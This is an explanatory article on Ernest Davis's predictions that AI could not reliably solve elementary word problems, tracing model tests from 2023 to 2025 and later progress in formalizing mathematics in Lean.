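# Ernest Davis's skeptical predictions about AI and mathematical problem solving

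## Ernest Davis and the claim about simple word problems

Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who studies commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences that people make without noticing and that programmers have found very hard to reproduce. Since the early 2020s he has also written papers, reviews and essays on what artificial intelligence can and cannot do in mathematics. The best known, *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2024), appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in a collection on how AI may change how mathematicians work. Adem introduced the collection in *A note from the Chief Editor* (2024).

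Davis's writing on the subject mixes reports of what AI could not do at the time, forecasts, and judgments of how much particular results mattered. Later events can confirm or refute the forecasts, but they don't change whether a report about 2023 was accurate. The *Bulletin* paper is mostly a report, with a handful of forecasts at the end, so whether Davis turned out right depends a good deal on which claims one considers.

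Davis's curriculum vitae lists a mathematics degree from MIT in 1977, a doctorate in computer science from Yale in 1984, and a post at New York University from 1983 on. He placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad as a high school junior and finished in the top five as a college sophomore in the Putnam exam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, according to the author note to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), an essay he wrote with Gary Marcus.

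On a home page from the late 1990s, Davis described his research as writing down the basic knowledge of the world that all humans share, systematically enough for a program, and giving the program techniques for using it. Most of that work concerned space and physical objects. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and now professor emeritus at the same university, sought him out because of his 1990 textbook on the subject, as the two recall in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (2025). They have since written a book and many articles together. Their 2015 survey, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, opens with questions that sound silly, such as whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad, or whether a pin pushed into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. Any adult can answer such questions, but Davis and Marcus judged that AI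 had made extremely slow progress on them.

### What a language model does

Almost every system in the *Bulletin* paper has at its core a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. In Davis's simplified account, a front-end program splits the user's prompt into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or mathematical symbols. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. Chatbots have extra machinery that lets them hold a conversation instead of continuing a monologue.

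The probabilities come from a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, α. Systems in 2023 had between about a billion and a trillion of these numbers, and training means choosing their values. The developers gather a body of text T, between 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ tokens, mostly from the web, and define an error E(α) that measures how far the model's predictions are from the text that comes next in T. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts α in small steps, each lowering the error a little. This takes months on large networks of computers.

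Nobody programs rules of grammar, multiplication tables or the value of a dime into a language model. The model acquires such information in training only because it helps with prediction. Davis wrote before there were reasoning models, which are language models further trained to write out long working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these models with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

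### Kinds of problem

Davis's claim concerns only some kinds of word problems. He sorts mathematical problems by how much ordinary language they contain and by what a solver has to know besides mathematics.

| Class | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic problem | Mathematical notation, with hardly any ordinary language | Solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 |
| Purely mathematical word problem | Ordinary language, but hardly any nonmathematical concepts | Find a prime p for which p + 36 is a square |
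| Real-world word problem | The solution needs some nonmathematical knowledge | How many days older was George Washington than Abraham Lincoln? |
| Commonsense word problem | The solution needs a significant amount of everyday knowledge, but nothing from an encyclopedia or an expert | Two people pass coins back and forth; how much does one of them end up with? |

The equation has the solutions 1, 2 and 3, and the prime is 13, since 13 + 36 = 49. A solver who knew only mathematics and English could find both answers. The Washington question also requires knowing two birth dates, which can't be worked out by reasoning. Commonsense word problems are a subset of the real-world ones, and Davis calls them elementary when they need only school-level mathematics. He admits that all these boundaries are vague.

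Solving a word problem takes knowledge of mathematics, the language the problem is written in, and the world. Knowledge of the world is the easiest of these to overlook. It includes common sense, which everyone past early childhood has. It also includes what Davis calls common knowledge, which every adult in one society has but an adult elsewhere may not, such as the value of American coins. Encyclopedic facts and professional expertise are knowledge of the world too, but a commonsense word problem by definition requires neither.

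Real-world problems are common in grade-school mathematics classes, less common in introductory college courses and almost absent from advanced ones. An AI system's weakness at them might therefore have little bearing on its ability to do research mathematics, a possibility that Davis discusses at the end of the paper.

### The two opening problems

The paper begins with two examples. In the first, George has three quarters, a dime and seven pennies, and Harriet has four quarters and four pennies. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change. Harriet then gives back half of her pennies. How much money does George have at the end?

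George starts with 75 + 10 + 7 = 92 cents. To make 31 cents, he needs exactly one quarter, because his other coins total only 17 cents and two quarters are too much. The remaining 6 cents must be pennies, because a dime is too much. He now has two quarters, a dime and one penny, or 61 cents. Harriet has 4 + 6 = 10 pennies and returns five of them, so George has 66 cents.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the question leaves a lot unstated. "Her pennies" means the pennies Harriet has by then, including the six she just received; a solver who halves her original four gets 63 cents. The solver must also track which coins changed hands, not only their value. The problem also relies on a principle about giving that is easy to state incompletely. In the January 2023 version, Davis wrote that if A gives X to B, then B now owns X. The *Bulletin* version adds that A no longer has it.

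The second problem involves an open cylindrical container, 8 cm across on the inside and 20 cm high. You pour in 200 cubic centimeters of water and then put in a solid cube of rock, 4 cm on a side, so that it sits flush on the bottom. How high is the water?

The container has a radius of 4 cm, so its cross-section has an area of 16π, or about 50.27 square centimeters. Before the cubic rock goes in, the water is 200/(16π), or about 3.98 cm, deep. The rock takes up 16 square centimeters of the floor and leaves about 34.27 around it. Filling that space to the top of the rock takes 4 × 34.27, or about 137 cubic centimeters of water, and there are 200 available, so the water covers the rock. A careless solver might miss this because the initial depth is slightly less than the rock's height of 4 cm. The water and rock together have a volume of 200 + 64 = 264 cubic centimeters, so the final water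 height is 264/(16π), or about 5.25 cm.

Anyone who assumed that the cube stuck out of the water would calculate a water level of 200/34.27, or about 5.84 cm, which is well above the top of the cube. Noticing the contradiction requires picturing the situation as well as applying a formula. Davis lists some of the physical assumptions behind the problem: solids keep their shape, liquids keep their volume but not their shape, and the two do not overlap. Solving it also requires assuming that the rock sinks, that it does not soak up water, that no water gets underneath it, and that the container is tall enough that nothing spills. People make these assumptions so readily that only the mathematics feels like work to them.

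### The claim and its dates

Davis wrote that, as of May 2023, no AI could "reliably solve elementary mathematical word problems." He said that problems this simple might seem well within reach of a technology that had made extraordinary progress in other areas.

Davis made the claim three times, with a slightly different scope each time. In January 2023 he wrote that, as of the end of 2022, no AI could reliably solve elementary commonsense word problems. The May wording drops "commonsense", so read literally it also covers purely mathematical word problems, though the paper's examples and argument are plainly about the commonsense kind. In December 2023, while revising a paragraph for publication, Davis wrote that there was still no system that worked reliably on problems comparable to the two at the start of the paper. This wording is the narrowest and the easiest to check.

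All three statements describe what AI could not do at a given time, so later progress does not make them false. Only a system from December 2023 that handled such problems reliably would refute the December version. The claim also does not imply that the weakness would last. Davis expected the details to become outdated quickly. In a footnote added that December, he wrote that the field had advanced "extremely rapidly" and that some of the paper's examples and assertions were already out of date. A rewrite seemed pointless to him because the new details would be obsolete within six months, but he maintained that the general discussion still held.

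Davis's claim depends largely on the word "reliably", but he did not specify how often a system must be right to count as reliable. A single answer to the coin problem, right or wrong, would not have settled the question. Supporting the claim takes a pattern of failure across many problems, and the evidence for that pattern comes from tests that Davis and others ran.

Davis made the same distinction in *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, a comic poem about a DeepMind system. He ranks AI mathematics programs below human beings "at the present date" but declines to guess how long this will last, offering forever, a century, a decade and "maybe less" as possibilities.

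### What Davis expected to follow

The forecasts are in the paper's last section, described in the introduction as brief and speculative. They concern what the weakness at word problems would mean for other mathematical work. None includes a date or an estimate of how long the weakness will persist. This makes them awkward to score, because if the weakness disappears, a forecast that it will hold back some activity has lost its premise, which is not quite the same as having failed.

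Davis doubted that the weakness was "very relevant" to building AI that constructs formal proofs in pure mathematics. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that software, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Davis accepted that mathematicians may well use common sense to find proofs, but said this did not mean a machine must. He compared this to chess, where the best programs play very well even though they cannot recognize and name a fork (one piece attacking two at once) or a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it), or discuss an article in a chess journal.

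The analogy between chess and formal proof is good within limits, since both have fixed rules and a mechanical test of success. Davis himself limited it to proofs of statements "given formal specifications." A person or program must first translate the mathematician's English into the formal language, and the analogy does not apply to that step.

Davis was more definite about applied mathematics, where he expected the limitations to be important. Putting a real situation into equations hides the commonsense reasoning but doesn't remove the need for it. His example from physics was LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector. Nobody can prove from first principles that the apparatus works, and understanding it takes an everyday grasp of its parts as well as technical knowledge. He thought common sense was even harder to avoid in biology, medicine and the social sciences, because a user has to know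 which features of a model correspond to reality and which are simplifications.

Davis extended this expectation to explaining mathematics to nonexperts and to teaching it, two activities that the January version does not discuss. His evidence for these is weaker. He looked through some recent articles in *Quanta Magazine* and found parties and buckets used to explain Ramsey numbers, and rock-paper-scissors used to explain a puzzle about dice. He conceded that these were not representative of research, since the magazine picks subjects partly because they connect with what readers already understand. On teaching, he observed only that instructors, particularly at elementary levels, often do best when they can tie the theory to what students know of the real world.

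Davis conjectured, "with much less confidence," that the same limitations would make it harder to build an AI that can read and understand mathematical articles written by people. He put this a little more strongly in the abstract, writing that the limitations "may well be important" for this task. He knew of no systematic study of how people think while reading a long proof, but thought common sense probably plays a significant part. He expected proofs that appeal to the reader's visual and spatial sense to be especially hard for a machine. He added that writing proofs that people find clear might well be easier for an AI than reading them, because AI researchers often find generation easier than comprehension.

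## Why Davis expected language models to fail, and what later systems changed

Davis had two kinds of reasons for doubting that AI could solve word problems reliably. Some concerned how people used language models to answer questions in 2022 and 2023, and developers have since changed those methods. Others applied to language models regardless of how people used them.

### Three routes to an answer

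In each arrangement Davis describes, a language model takes a word problem, sometimes with instructions or worked examples, and produces an answer, a computer program or a formal statement.

The simplest approach is to ask the model directly for the answer, which can work well for simple mathematics but fails for harder problems. Given a few examples, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer.

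A language model that writes a program can leave the calculation to a computer. Drori and colleagues (2022) tried this on undergraduate mathematics problems from MIT and Columbia, using Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. A front-end program added stock phrases such as "Use sympy" (sympy is an algebra library), Codex wrote the Python code, and a computer ran it. If the result was wrong, the system tried again with similar solved problems in the prompt, a step that depends on already having the right answer. Drori and colleagues reported 81% success, which Davis calls highly misleading. In one of their published successes, the question asked for a derivative to be computed from the definition, but the program called sympy's derivative function instead.

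Davis also objected that the model writes the whole program before any calculation happens, so the program has to work for every possible set of numbers. His example is deciding whether an object of complicated shape fits in a cylindrical hole. It fits if its diameter is smaller than the hole's, and it doesn't if it contains a sphere wider than the hole. Between those limits, the geometry can get very hard. A question about a pebble and a drainpipe needs none of that geometry, but the model still has to write it into the program, even though the computer can skip it when the program runs.

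This argument assumes that all the numerical work waits until the program runs, an assumption Davis marks with the word "presumably". But the model has the numbers in its prompt, so it could write a one-line program for a small pebble. Later systems avoid the objection because they no longer follow this fixed order. In January, a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, explained that people used to extract the code from a model's output and give it to Lean themselves. Now the model can run Lean as a tool, read the error messages, and revise its code or submit it. With Python as the tool, a model can compare the two diameters first and stop there if that answers the question.

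The third route is autoformalization, the automatic translation of problems into the language of a proof assistant. Wu and colleagues (2022) had two language models, Codex and Google's PaLM, translate competition problems for the proof assistant Isabelle. When a problem asked for a number, the researchers added the correct answer to the question, which Davis considers fair as a test of translation but not of problem solving. The translation was perfect 25% of the time.

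One of the problems says that girls lining up in rows of eight have seven left over, and asks how many would be left over in rows of four. PaLM correctly formalized this as "if n mod 8 = 7, then n mod 4 = 3." In another problem, Annie at (6, −20) and Barbara at (1, 14) meet at the closest point equidistant from both, then walk up to Charlie at (7/2, 2). They meet at the midpoint, (7/2, −3), and so walk 5 units up. Codex instead wrote that Annie's and Barbara's starting distances from Charlie add up to 5. Wu and colleagues had marked this formal statement correct, but it is false because the sum is about 34.4.

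Davis saw the same weakness in systems that used GPT-4 to write queries for WolframAlpha, a hand-built program with a large store of mathematics and facts. These systems did very well when turning the English into mathematics was straightforward, but were unreliable when it required real reasoning, especially about space or sequences of events. A model has to determine what to calculate or prove before it can use a calculator or proof assistant, so better tools don't handle the commonsense part of a word problem.

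### A false proof of Fermat's little theorem

The most general of Davis's objections was that a model producing one word at a time can neither plan what it will write nor go back and correct it. His evidence was a proof that he obtained on May 20, 2023 from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4. He had asked for a proof by induction of Fermat's little theorem. The theorem covers any prime p and any whole number a that p does not divide. It states that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, or aᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1 (mod p). The output went like this:

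1. For a = 1, the theorem holds, because 1ᵖ⁻¹ = 1.
2. Suppose that it holds for some k, so that kᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 1.
3. Expand (k + 1)ᵖ⁻¹ into kᵖ⁻¹ + (p − 1)kᵖ⁻² + … + (p − 1)k + 1.
4. Drop every term except the first and last, because p divides p − 1.
5. This leaves 1 + 1, so (k + 1)ᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 2. Therefore aᵖ⁻¹ ≡ 2 for every a, which completes the proof.

Step 4 is wrong because p cannot divide the smaller positive number p − 1. If a = 2 and p = 3, the conclusion implies that 2² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, but 4 leaves a remainder of 1. With k = 1, the expansion in step 3 is 1 + 2 + 1, and step 4 drops the 2. The conclusion also contradicts step 1 and is not the statement the induction was meant to prove.

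Davis thought the output was a garbled version of a correct, memorized proof that aᵖ ≡ a. When the exponent is p instead of p − 1, p does divide all the middle coefficients, so (k + 1)ᵖ ≡ kᵖ + 1 ≡ k + 1. He was confident that GPT-4 would not have made either mistake in a neutral context. He thought the model treated "p divides p − 1" as an unlikely sequence of tokens rather than an impossibility, and that its tendency to produce something resembling a familiar proof outweighed that unlikeliness.

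Reasoning models still produce one token after another, but before answering they can sketch a plan, test a claim on small numbers such as 2 and 3, and abandon it if it fails. Davis was right that language models generate text this way, but that does not prevent them from planning or correcting themselves. Earlier models could not do so because people treated the model's first output as the finished answer.

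This kind of correction is not fully dependable. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) still identified unreliability as the limit on language models in mathematical research. Their remedy was to have the models write proofs in Lean, which rejects a false step whether or not the model would have noticed it. Even a basic agent that alternated between writing and checking with Lean matched their best agent's successes on a set of open problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

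### Combined skills, easy questions and artifacts

Davis warned that a system able to do each part of a task may fail at the whole. One version of GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but scored 21.3% on problems with two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (2 + 4) × 6. Commonsense word problems combine more skills than that. Davis observed this weakness in the models of the time but gave no argument that every language model must share it. Writing out the steps helps, because a model that has written 2 + 4 = 6 has only one operation left.

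He also warned against assuming that success on hard problems carries over to easier ones. In May 2023 he told Bing Chat about four children playing marbles. Harry had three red and two blue, Ann one red and one white, Ted two white and one green, and Carol one blue and one green, for a total of 12. Bing Chat gave the total as 11 before listing the four holdings correctly, so it had produced a sum without first writing out what it was adding. It also counted 16 words in a sentence of 17.

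A reasoning model can make the list before counting, and a model with access to Python can have a program do the counting. Those changes address the marble problem but not Davis's warning about what people may conclude from a test score. He knew of no mathematical benchmark at the time that tested counting, so a high score could not have revealed a model's trouble with it.

A high score can also come from an artifact. Patel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on a collection of arithmetic problems, and it appeared to have learned to multiply if a problem contains "every" and divide if it contains "each". This rule gives the following results on Davis's examples.

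| Problem | Result of the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 letters at every house, 8 houses: how many letters? | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 |
| 3 letters at every house, 24 letters: how many houses? | 3 × 24 = 72 | 8 |
| 8 dollars earned, 2 for each lawn: how many lawns? | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 4 |
| 4 lawns mowed, 2 dollars for each: how much earned? | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 8 |

Problems that fit the rule were apparently more common in the collection than problems that broke it, so following the rule would raise a model's score on a test drawn from the same collection. Davis regards artifacts as a persistent problem in all machine learning, and neither reasoning nor tools remove the cause. If a model picks the wrong operation, a calculator will compute the result accurately but won't correct the choice. A proof assistant is a stronger safeguard because a proof that merely resembles a good one will fail its checks,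 but it can't check whether the statement proved is the intended one.

### Two bets on formalization

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus's reply, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. He had adapted the list from a text that he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. The last item was converting "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" from natural language into a form that a computer could verify. Marcus would lose the bet only if AI could do at least three of the five, so he could win even if it could do this one.

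The same task was the last of ten in a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage credit Davis, who is not a party to the bet, with originally framing the mathematical challenge.

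After a discussion between Davis and the mathematician Daniel Litt, a footnote to the word "arbitrary" made the task easier by excluding papers that need a great deal of missing background. The test would use only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that a reader could trace back to such libraries with a limited number of extra pages. The two sides did not set that limit. Success would mean formalizing 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics, though the judges have the final say. The 20-paper requirement also gives "reliably" a definite meaning, which Davis's statements about word problems never did.

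### Published proofs in 2026

The 25% result came from short competition problems. Research papers contain long chains of definitions and lemmas, many of them missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. *AIProver* (2026) describes a single call to a language model as "ill-equipped" for such papers. Current systems use many calls. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, explains how one mathematician formalizes proofs with ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. A coordinating agent maps the proof as a graph of statements and the implications between them. The key statements are written in Lean and frozen so that other agents can't change them. Up to a dozen agents write and audit the rest. A cheap model gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models fix its errors. Formalizing a 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines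 of Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates the change to the summer of 2026. In May, a Meta paper that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a swarm of agents had produced in 11 days. (This is the theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, not Fermat's little theorem, on which Bing Chat failed.) Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has funding to formalize the theorem himself, compiled the 13.4 million lines, ran a separate checking program on them, and reported in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof checks out. In November, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

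The largest collection so far is Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, from early December. It covers about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). Lean has accepted the proofs with no gaps left in them. According to the project's page, humans still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers. In the Chinese report's count, 1,109 entries are marked as having a refuted key claim, but a mismatch does not show that the paper was wrong, since the formal translation may be at fault.

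Errors in translating ordinary language into formal statements remain the main reason for caution. Annie and Barbara's problem went wrong at this step in 2022. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also found that, of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The meaning of the theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard knew of nobody who had checked them all carefully. He considered the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which agents translate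 the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original.

Missing background is another obstacle, the one that the footnote to the 2024 bet tries to exclude. By August, according to Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, Buzzard's team had formalized the statements, without the proofs, of only about 20% of the papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. Many of the others mention objects that Mathlib does not yet define. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks that required them to build missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended more on the ability to build these than on the area of mathematics. The Fermat and finite-group projects show that AI can build such background on a huge scale, but they were major efforts, not routine conversions of arbitrary papers.

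The bet also requires converting a proof, which is more than formally proving the same theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers behind it. The code follows the broad classical strategy, but some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated established an error. A strict judge might still hesitate to call the code a conversion of the published proof.

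Even so, the softened condition looks close to met, a year before the 2027 deadline. In a November tutorial, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer basic prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. That is nearly the class of papers in the footnote. No one has yet run the trial itself, with 20 papers from different areas, chosen by someone else, and a person checking every statement. The 2022 version, with "arbitrary" taken literally, is harder, and it remains open because it concerns 2029. But after a year in which AI went from error-ridden textbooks to the classification of finite simple groups, it looks like a poor forecast.

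Davis's tentative conjecture about reading mathematics also looks less plausible now. Written proofs leave out steps, and a system that formalizes them has to reconstruct those steps or find that they don't work. The system in *Beyond the Library* produced checked proofs for seven research papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and found a gap in one of the conference proofs. A system probably couldn't do that without following the argument in some detail.

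Formalizing a paper only partly tests whether a system can read it, however. Armstrong recommends giving the agents several accounts of the same theorem when they exist, and an agent that can't follow one passage may find its own way to the result. Armstrong's examples are also mostly about fluid equations, and the 20 test papers in *Paper2Lean* (2026), another system for formalizing whole papers, are all in optimization. Davis expected proofs that rely on visual intuition to be the hardest for a machine to read, and results in these fields provide little evidence about such proofs.

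## How models scored on simple problems, from Davis's tests to 2026

Davis has published three tests of language models on mathematics closer to the level of the problems about George's pennies and the rock in the cylinder than to that of research papers. The first took place in the summer of 2023, soon after he wrote that no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems, and the last took place in June 2025.

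### The 105 problems of 2023 and 2024

For the first test, Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, gave GPT-4 a set of 105 original problems in mathematics and science. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was then on leave at OpenAI. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, he called the project an "adversarial collaboration" because he was excited about what language models would soon be good for, while Davis was often skeptical of OpenAI's claims. The two men ran every problem once with the WolframAlpha plug-in and once with Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

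Davis wrote two of the three groups of problems. The 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems are calculations, some long and tedious, that mostly use high school or first-year college science. The 53 "Calculation-Free" questions need general knowledge and perhaps a map, but no pencil or calculator. Aaronson wrote the 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems, which he meant to be more interesting in themselves.

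In September 2024, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024). The 2023 scores include partial credit.

| Group | Problems | GPT-4 with WolframAlpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
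| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would average 22.6 on the calculation-free questions, so GPT-4's scores there are weaker than they look.

GPT-4 did best on problems that a single formula could solve. With either plug-in, it found the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible modulo 2 (about 0.289). Davis and Aaronson guessed that it performed overall like a middling undergraduate, but it failed some questions that a middling high school student should find easy.

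In one of these, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, and the question is whether he could be telling the truth. He could, because the lake is hundreds of miles long, but GPT-4 answered no with both plug-ins. That answer would be correct for a landmark small enough to treat as a point, since Joe and Beth could then live at most 20 miles apart. On seven yes-or-no questions of this type, GPT-4 got four right with WolframAlpha and three with Code Interpreter, about what random guessing would achieve. On eight questions about what an observer on the moon would see during an eclipse, each with eight options, it got two right with WolframAlpha and three with Code Interpreter.

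Another problem asked for the angle between Sirius and the sun as seen from Vega, which is 5.6 degrees. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter answered that the angle depends on the time of year and the time of day, partly because the earth rotates, even though the observer in the question is not on the earth.

Other errors came from the way GPT-4 used its tools. When sorting historical events by date, it called WolframAlpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped without getting it, although GPT-4 can give the date without any plug-in. In a problem about twin stars, WolframAlpha returned the correct distance in meters, but GPT-4 failed to convert it into astronomical units in eight calls. *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, an essay in Marcus's newsletter, pointed out that reliable calculation did not make GPT-4 reliable on word problems.

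The problem about the rock in the cylinder was one of the 105. GPT-4 solved it with Code Interpreter but not with WolframAlpha, so by the summer of 2023 an AI could solve at least one of the *Bulletin* paper's two opening problems. Davis's claim was that AI could not solve such problems reliably, and the scores of 10 and 8.25 out of 32 support that claim as of that summer.

A year later, o1-preview got 90 of the 105 problems right, against 58 points for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter. Davis found that it still had trouble with spatial reasoning. The score of 24 out of 32 may be slightly generous, since he also describes errors on a pendulum problem and a bank account problem that are not among the eight he counted as wrong. The second test also had a weakness that the first did not, because o1-preview's training data may have included the problems and GPT-4's outputs, which Davis and Aaronson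 had put online in August 2023.

### Twenty problems in 2025

In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) reports a test with 17 new problems and three old ones. He wanted problems that were slightly unusual but could be solved with a calculator and a sketch by a talented mathematics major who is not an olympiad medalist. They cover geometry, calculus, probability, number theory and some real analysis.

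Davis also wanted the problems in the 2025 test to be purely mathematical, requiring no outside facts. That makes the test a poor check on his best-known claim, which is about problems that require everyday knowledge. It does test spatial reasoning and combining several steps, two weaknesses he had seen in earlier models.

Davis ran three versions of ChatGPT between June 18 and 21, 2025. The best was o4-mini-high with web search, which scored about 83%, or perhaps 86% with partial credit. Without web search, o4-mini-high scored 65%, while o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how generously two of its proofs are graded. Davis could not explain why web search should help with geometry. In the one problem where the model had clearly used the web, it listed seven unhelpful references and got the answer wrong. Some of the difference between the scores may be due to chance, since there were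 20 problems.

Davis concluded that the best model had largely mastered this kind of mathematics, and that it would now take hard work to find a large, varied set of such problems that it fails. He described the problems as the work of "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to confuse a language model. For one problem, he had spent three hours proving that a certain pentagon fits inside an ellipse, but all three models found a much simpler proof using a theorem of Cauchy's that he had not known.

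Two of the old problems show the change since 2023. GPT-4 misinterpreted the pendulum problem with both plug-ins, and o1-preview made a sign error in it. On the other problem, finding the coordinates of a cube's corner after a rotation, Davis recalled that the model he tried in 2024 was "nowhere close" to an answer. All three models tested in 2025 solved both problems. The solutions had been online for nearly two years by then, but they were also online when the 2024 model failed.

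### What the 2025 models got wrong

One of the failures involves the ceiling of a number, ⌈x⌉, which is the smallest integer that is at least x. For example, ⌈2.5⌉ = 3 and ⌈−2.5⌉ = −2. The problem asks for all x with 32 ≤ ⌈x⌉·x ≤ 50. The ceiling is constant between one integer and the next, so a solver can take its possible values one at a time, and only four of them give solutions.

| ⌈x⌉ | Values of x | ⌈x⌉·x | Values of x that qualify |
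|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −8 < x ≤ −7 | from 49 up to, but not including, 56 | −50/7 ≤ x ≤ −7 |
| −6 | −7 < x ≤ −6 | from 36 up to, but not including, 42 | all |
| 6 | 5 < x ≤ 6 | above 30, up to 36 | 16/3 ≤ x ≤ 6 |
| 7 | 6 < x ≤ 7 | above 42, up to 49 | all |

The solution is therefore [−50/7, −6] together with [16/3, 7]. Both o3 and o4-mini-high with web search left out the negative interval, even though the problem includes ⌈−2.5⌉ as an example. The version without web search got it right.

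Davis's printed solution is slightly wrong here too, because it excludes −6, although (−6)·(−6) = 36 is within the limits. His printed solutions to the problem's other two parts also contain mistakes. For ⌈x⌉ = 5x/4, he omits x = 0. For ⌈x⌉² − x² = 25, he gives x = √(q² − 25) for every integer q above 6, but q must be above 13. (With q = 10, x is about 8.66, and its ceiling is 9, not 10.) Davis marked all three models right on these two parts, and it is unclear whether he graded them against the faulty solutions or only made the mistakes when writing the solutions up.

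All three models failed the third of the old problems, which is about a satellite in a circular orbit that passes over both poles. The satellite is 24,042 km above the ground and goes around the Earth every 14 hours 40 minutes. At 1:00 PM it is heading south, directly above a point at 40° north, 10° west. When will it next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40° north, and at what longitude?

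For a high satellite, being directly above 40° north is very different from being in the plane of 40° north. That plane is about 4,100 km north of the equator's plane. The satellite is some 30,400 km from the earth's center, so when it is above 40° north at 1:00 PM, it is nearly 20,000 km north of the equator's plane. It reaches the plane of 40° north when it is above latitude 7.7° north, because 30,400 × sin 7.7° is about 4,100. By then it has covered 32.3° of its orbit, which takes 79 minutes, and the earth has turned 19.8° to the east. So the satellite crosses the plane at 2:19 PM, at about 29.8° west.

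None of the three models distinguished between the two phrases. With the original wording, all three took both to mean "directly above", which would put the answer at about 11:36 PM. When Davis added the earth's radius and the satellite's altitude to the problem, all three took both to refer to the plane, which leads to about 8:58 PM.

The failure that Davis found most striking was on a problem whose answer is easy to see in a sketch. A left region has x between −5 and −4, and a right region has x between 4 and 5. One line cuts both regions in half. A second line has a third of the left region and three quarters of the right region below it. The task is to find where the two lines can cross. The second line must run lower than the first somewhere in the left region and higher somewhere in the right one, so they cross at some x between −5 and 5. All three models answered that x could be any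 real number, and two of them gave vague, incoherent proofs.

### How much the three tests can show

Because Davis and Aaronson wrote new problems, GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers. They also read every output in full, so they could distinguish misunderstood questions from algebra mistakes. But the samples are small and reflect the tastes of one or two people, and Davis and Aaronson called their absolute scores "meaningless in themselves". The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is more informative because the problems stayed the same, but it can't include the 83% from 2025.

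Handmade answer keys also contain mistakes. In September 2024, Davis and Aaronson noticed that they had misworded two of the 2023 problems and miscalculated the answer to one. They judged that GPT-4's errors on both problems were much worse than these mistakes could explain.

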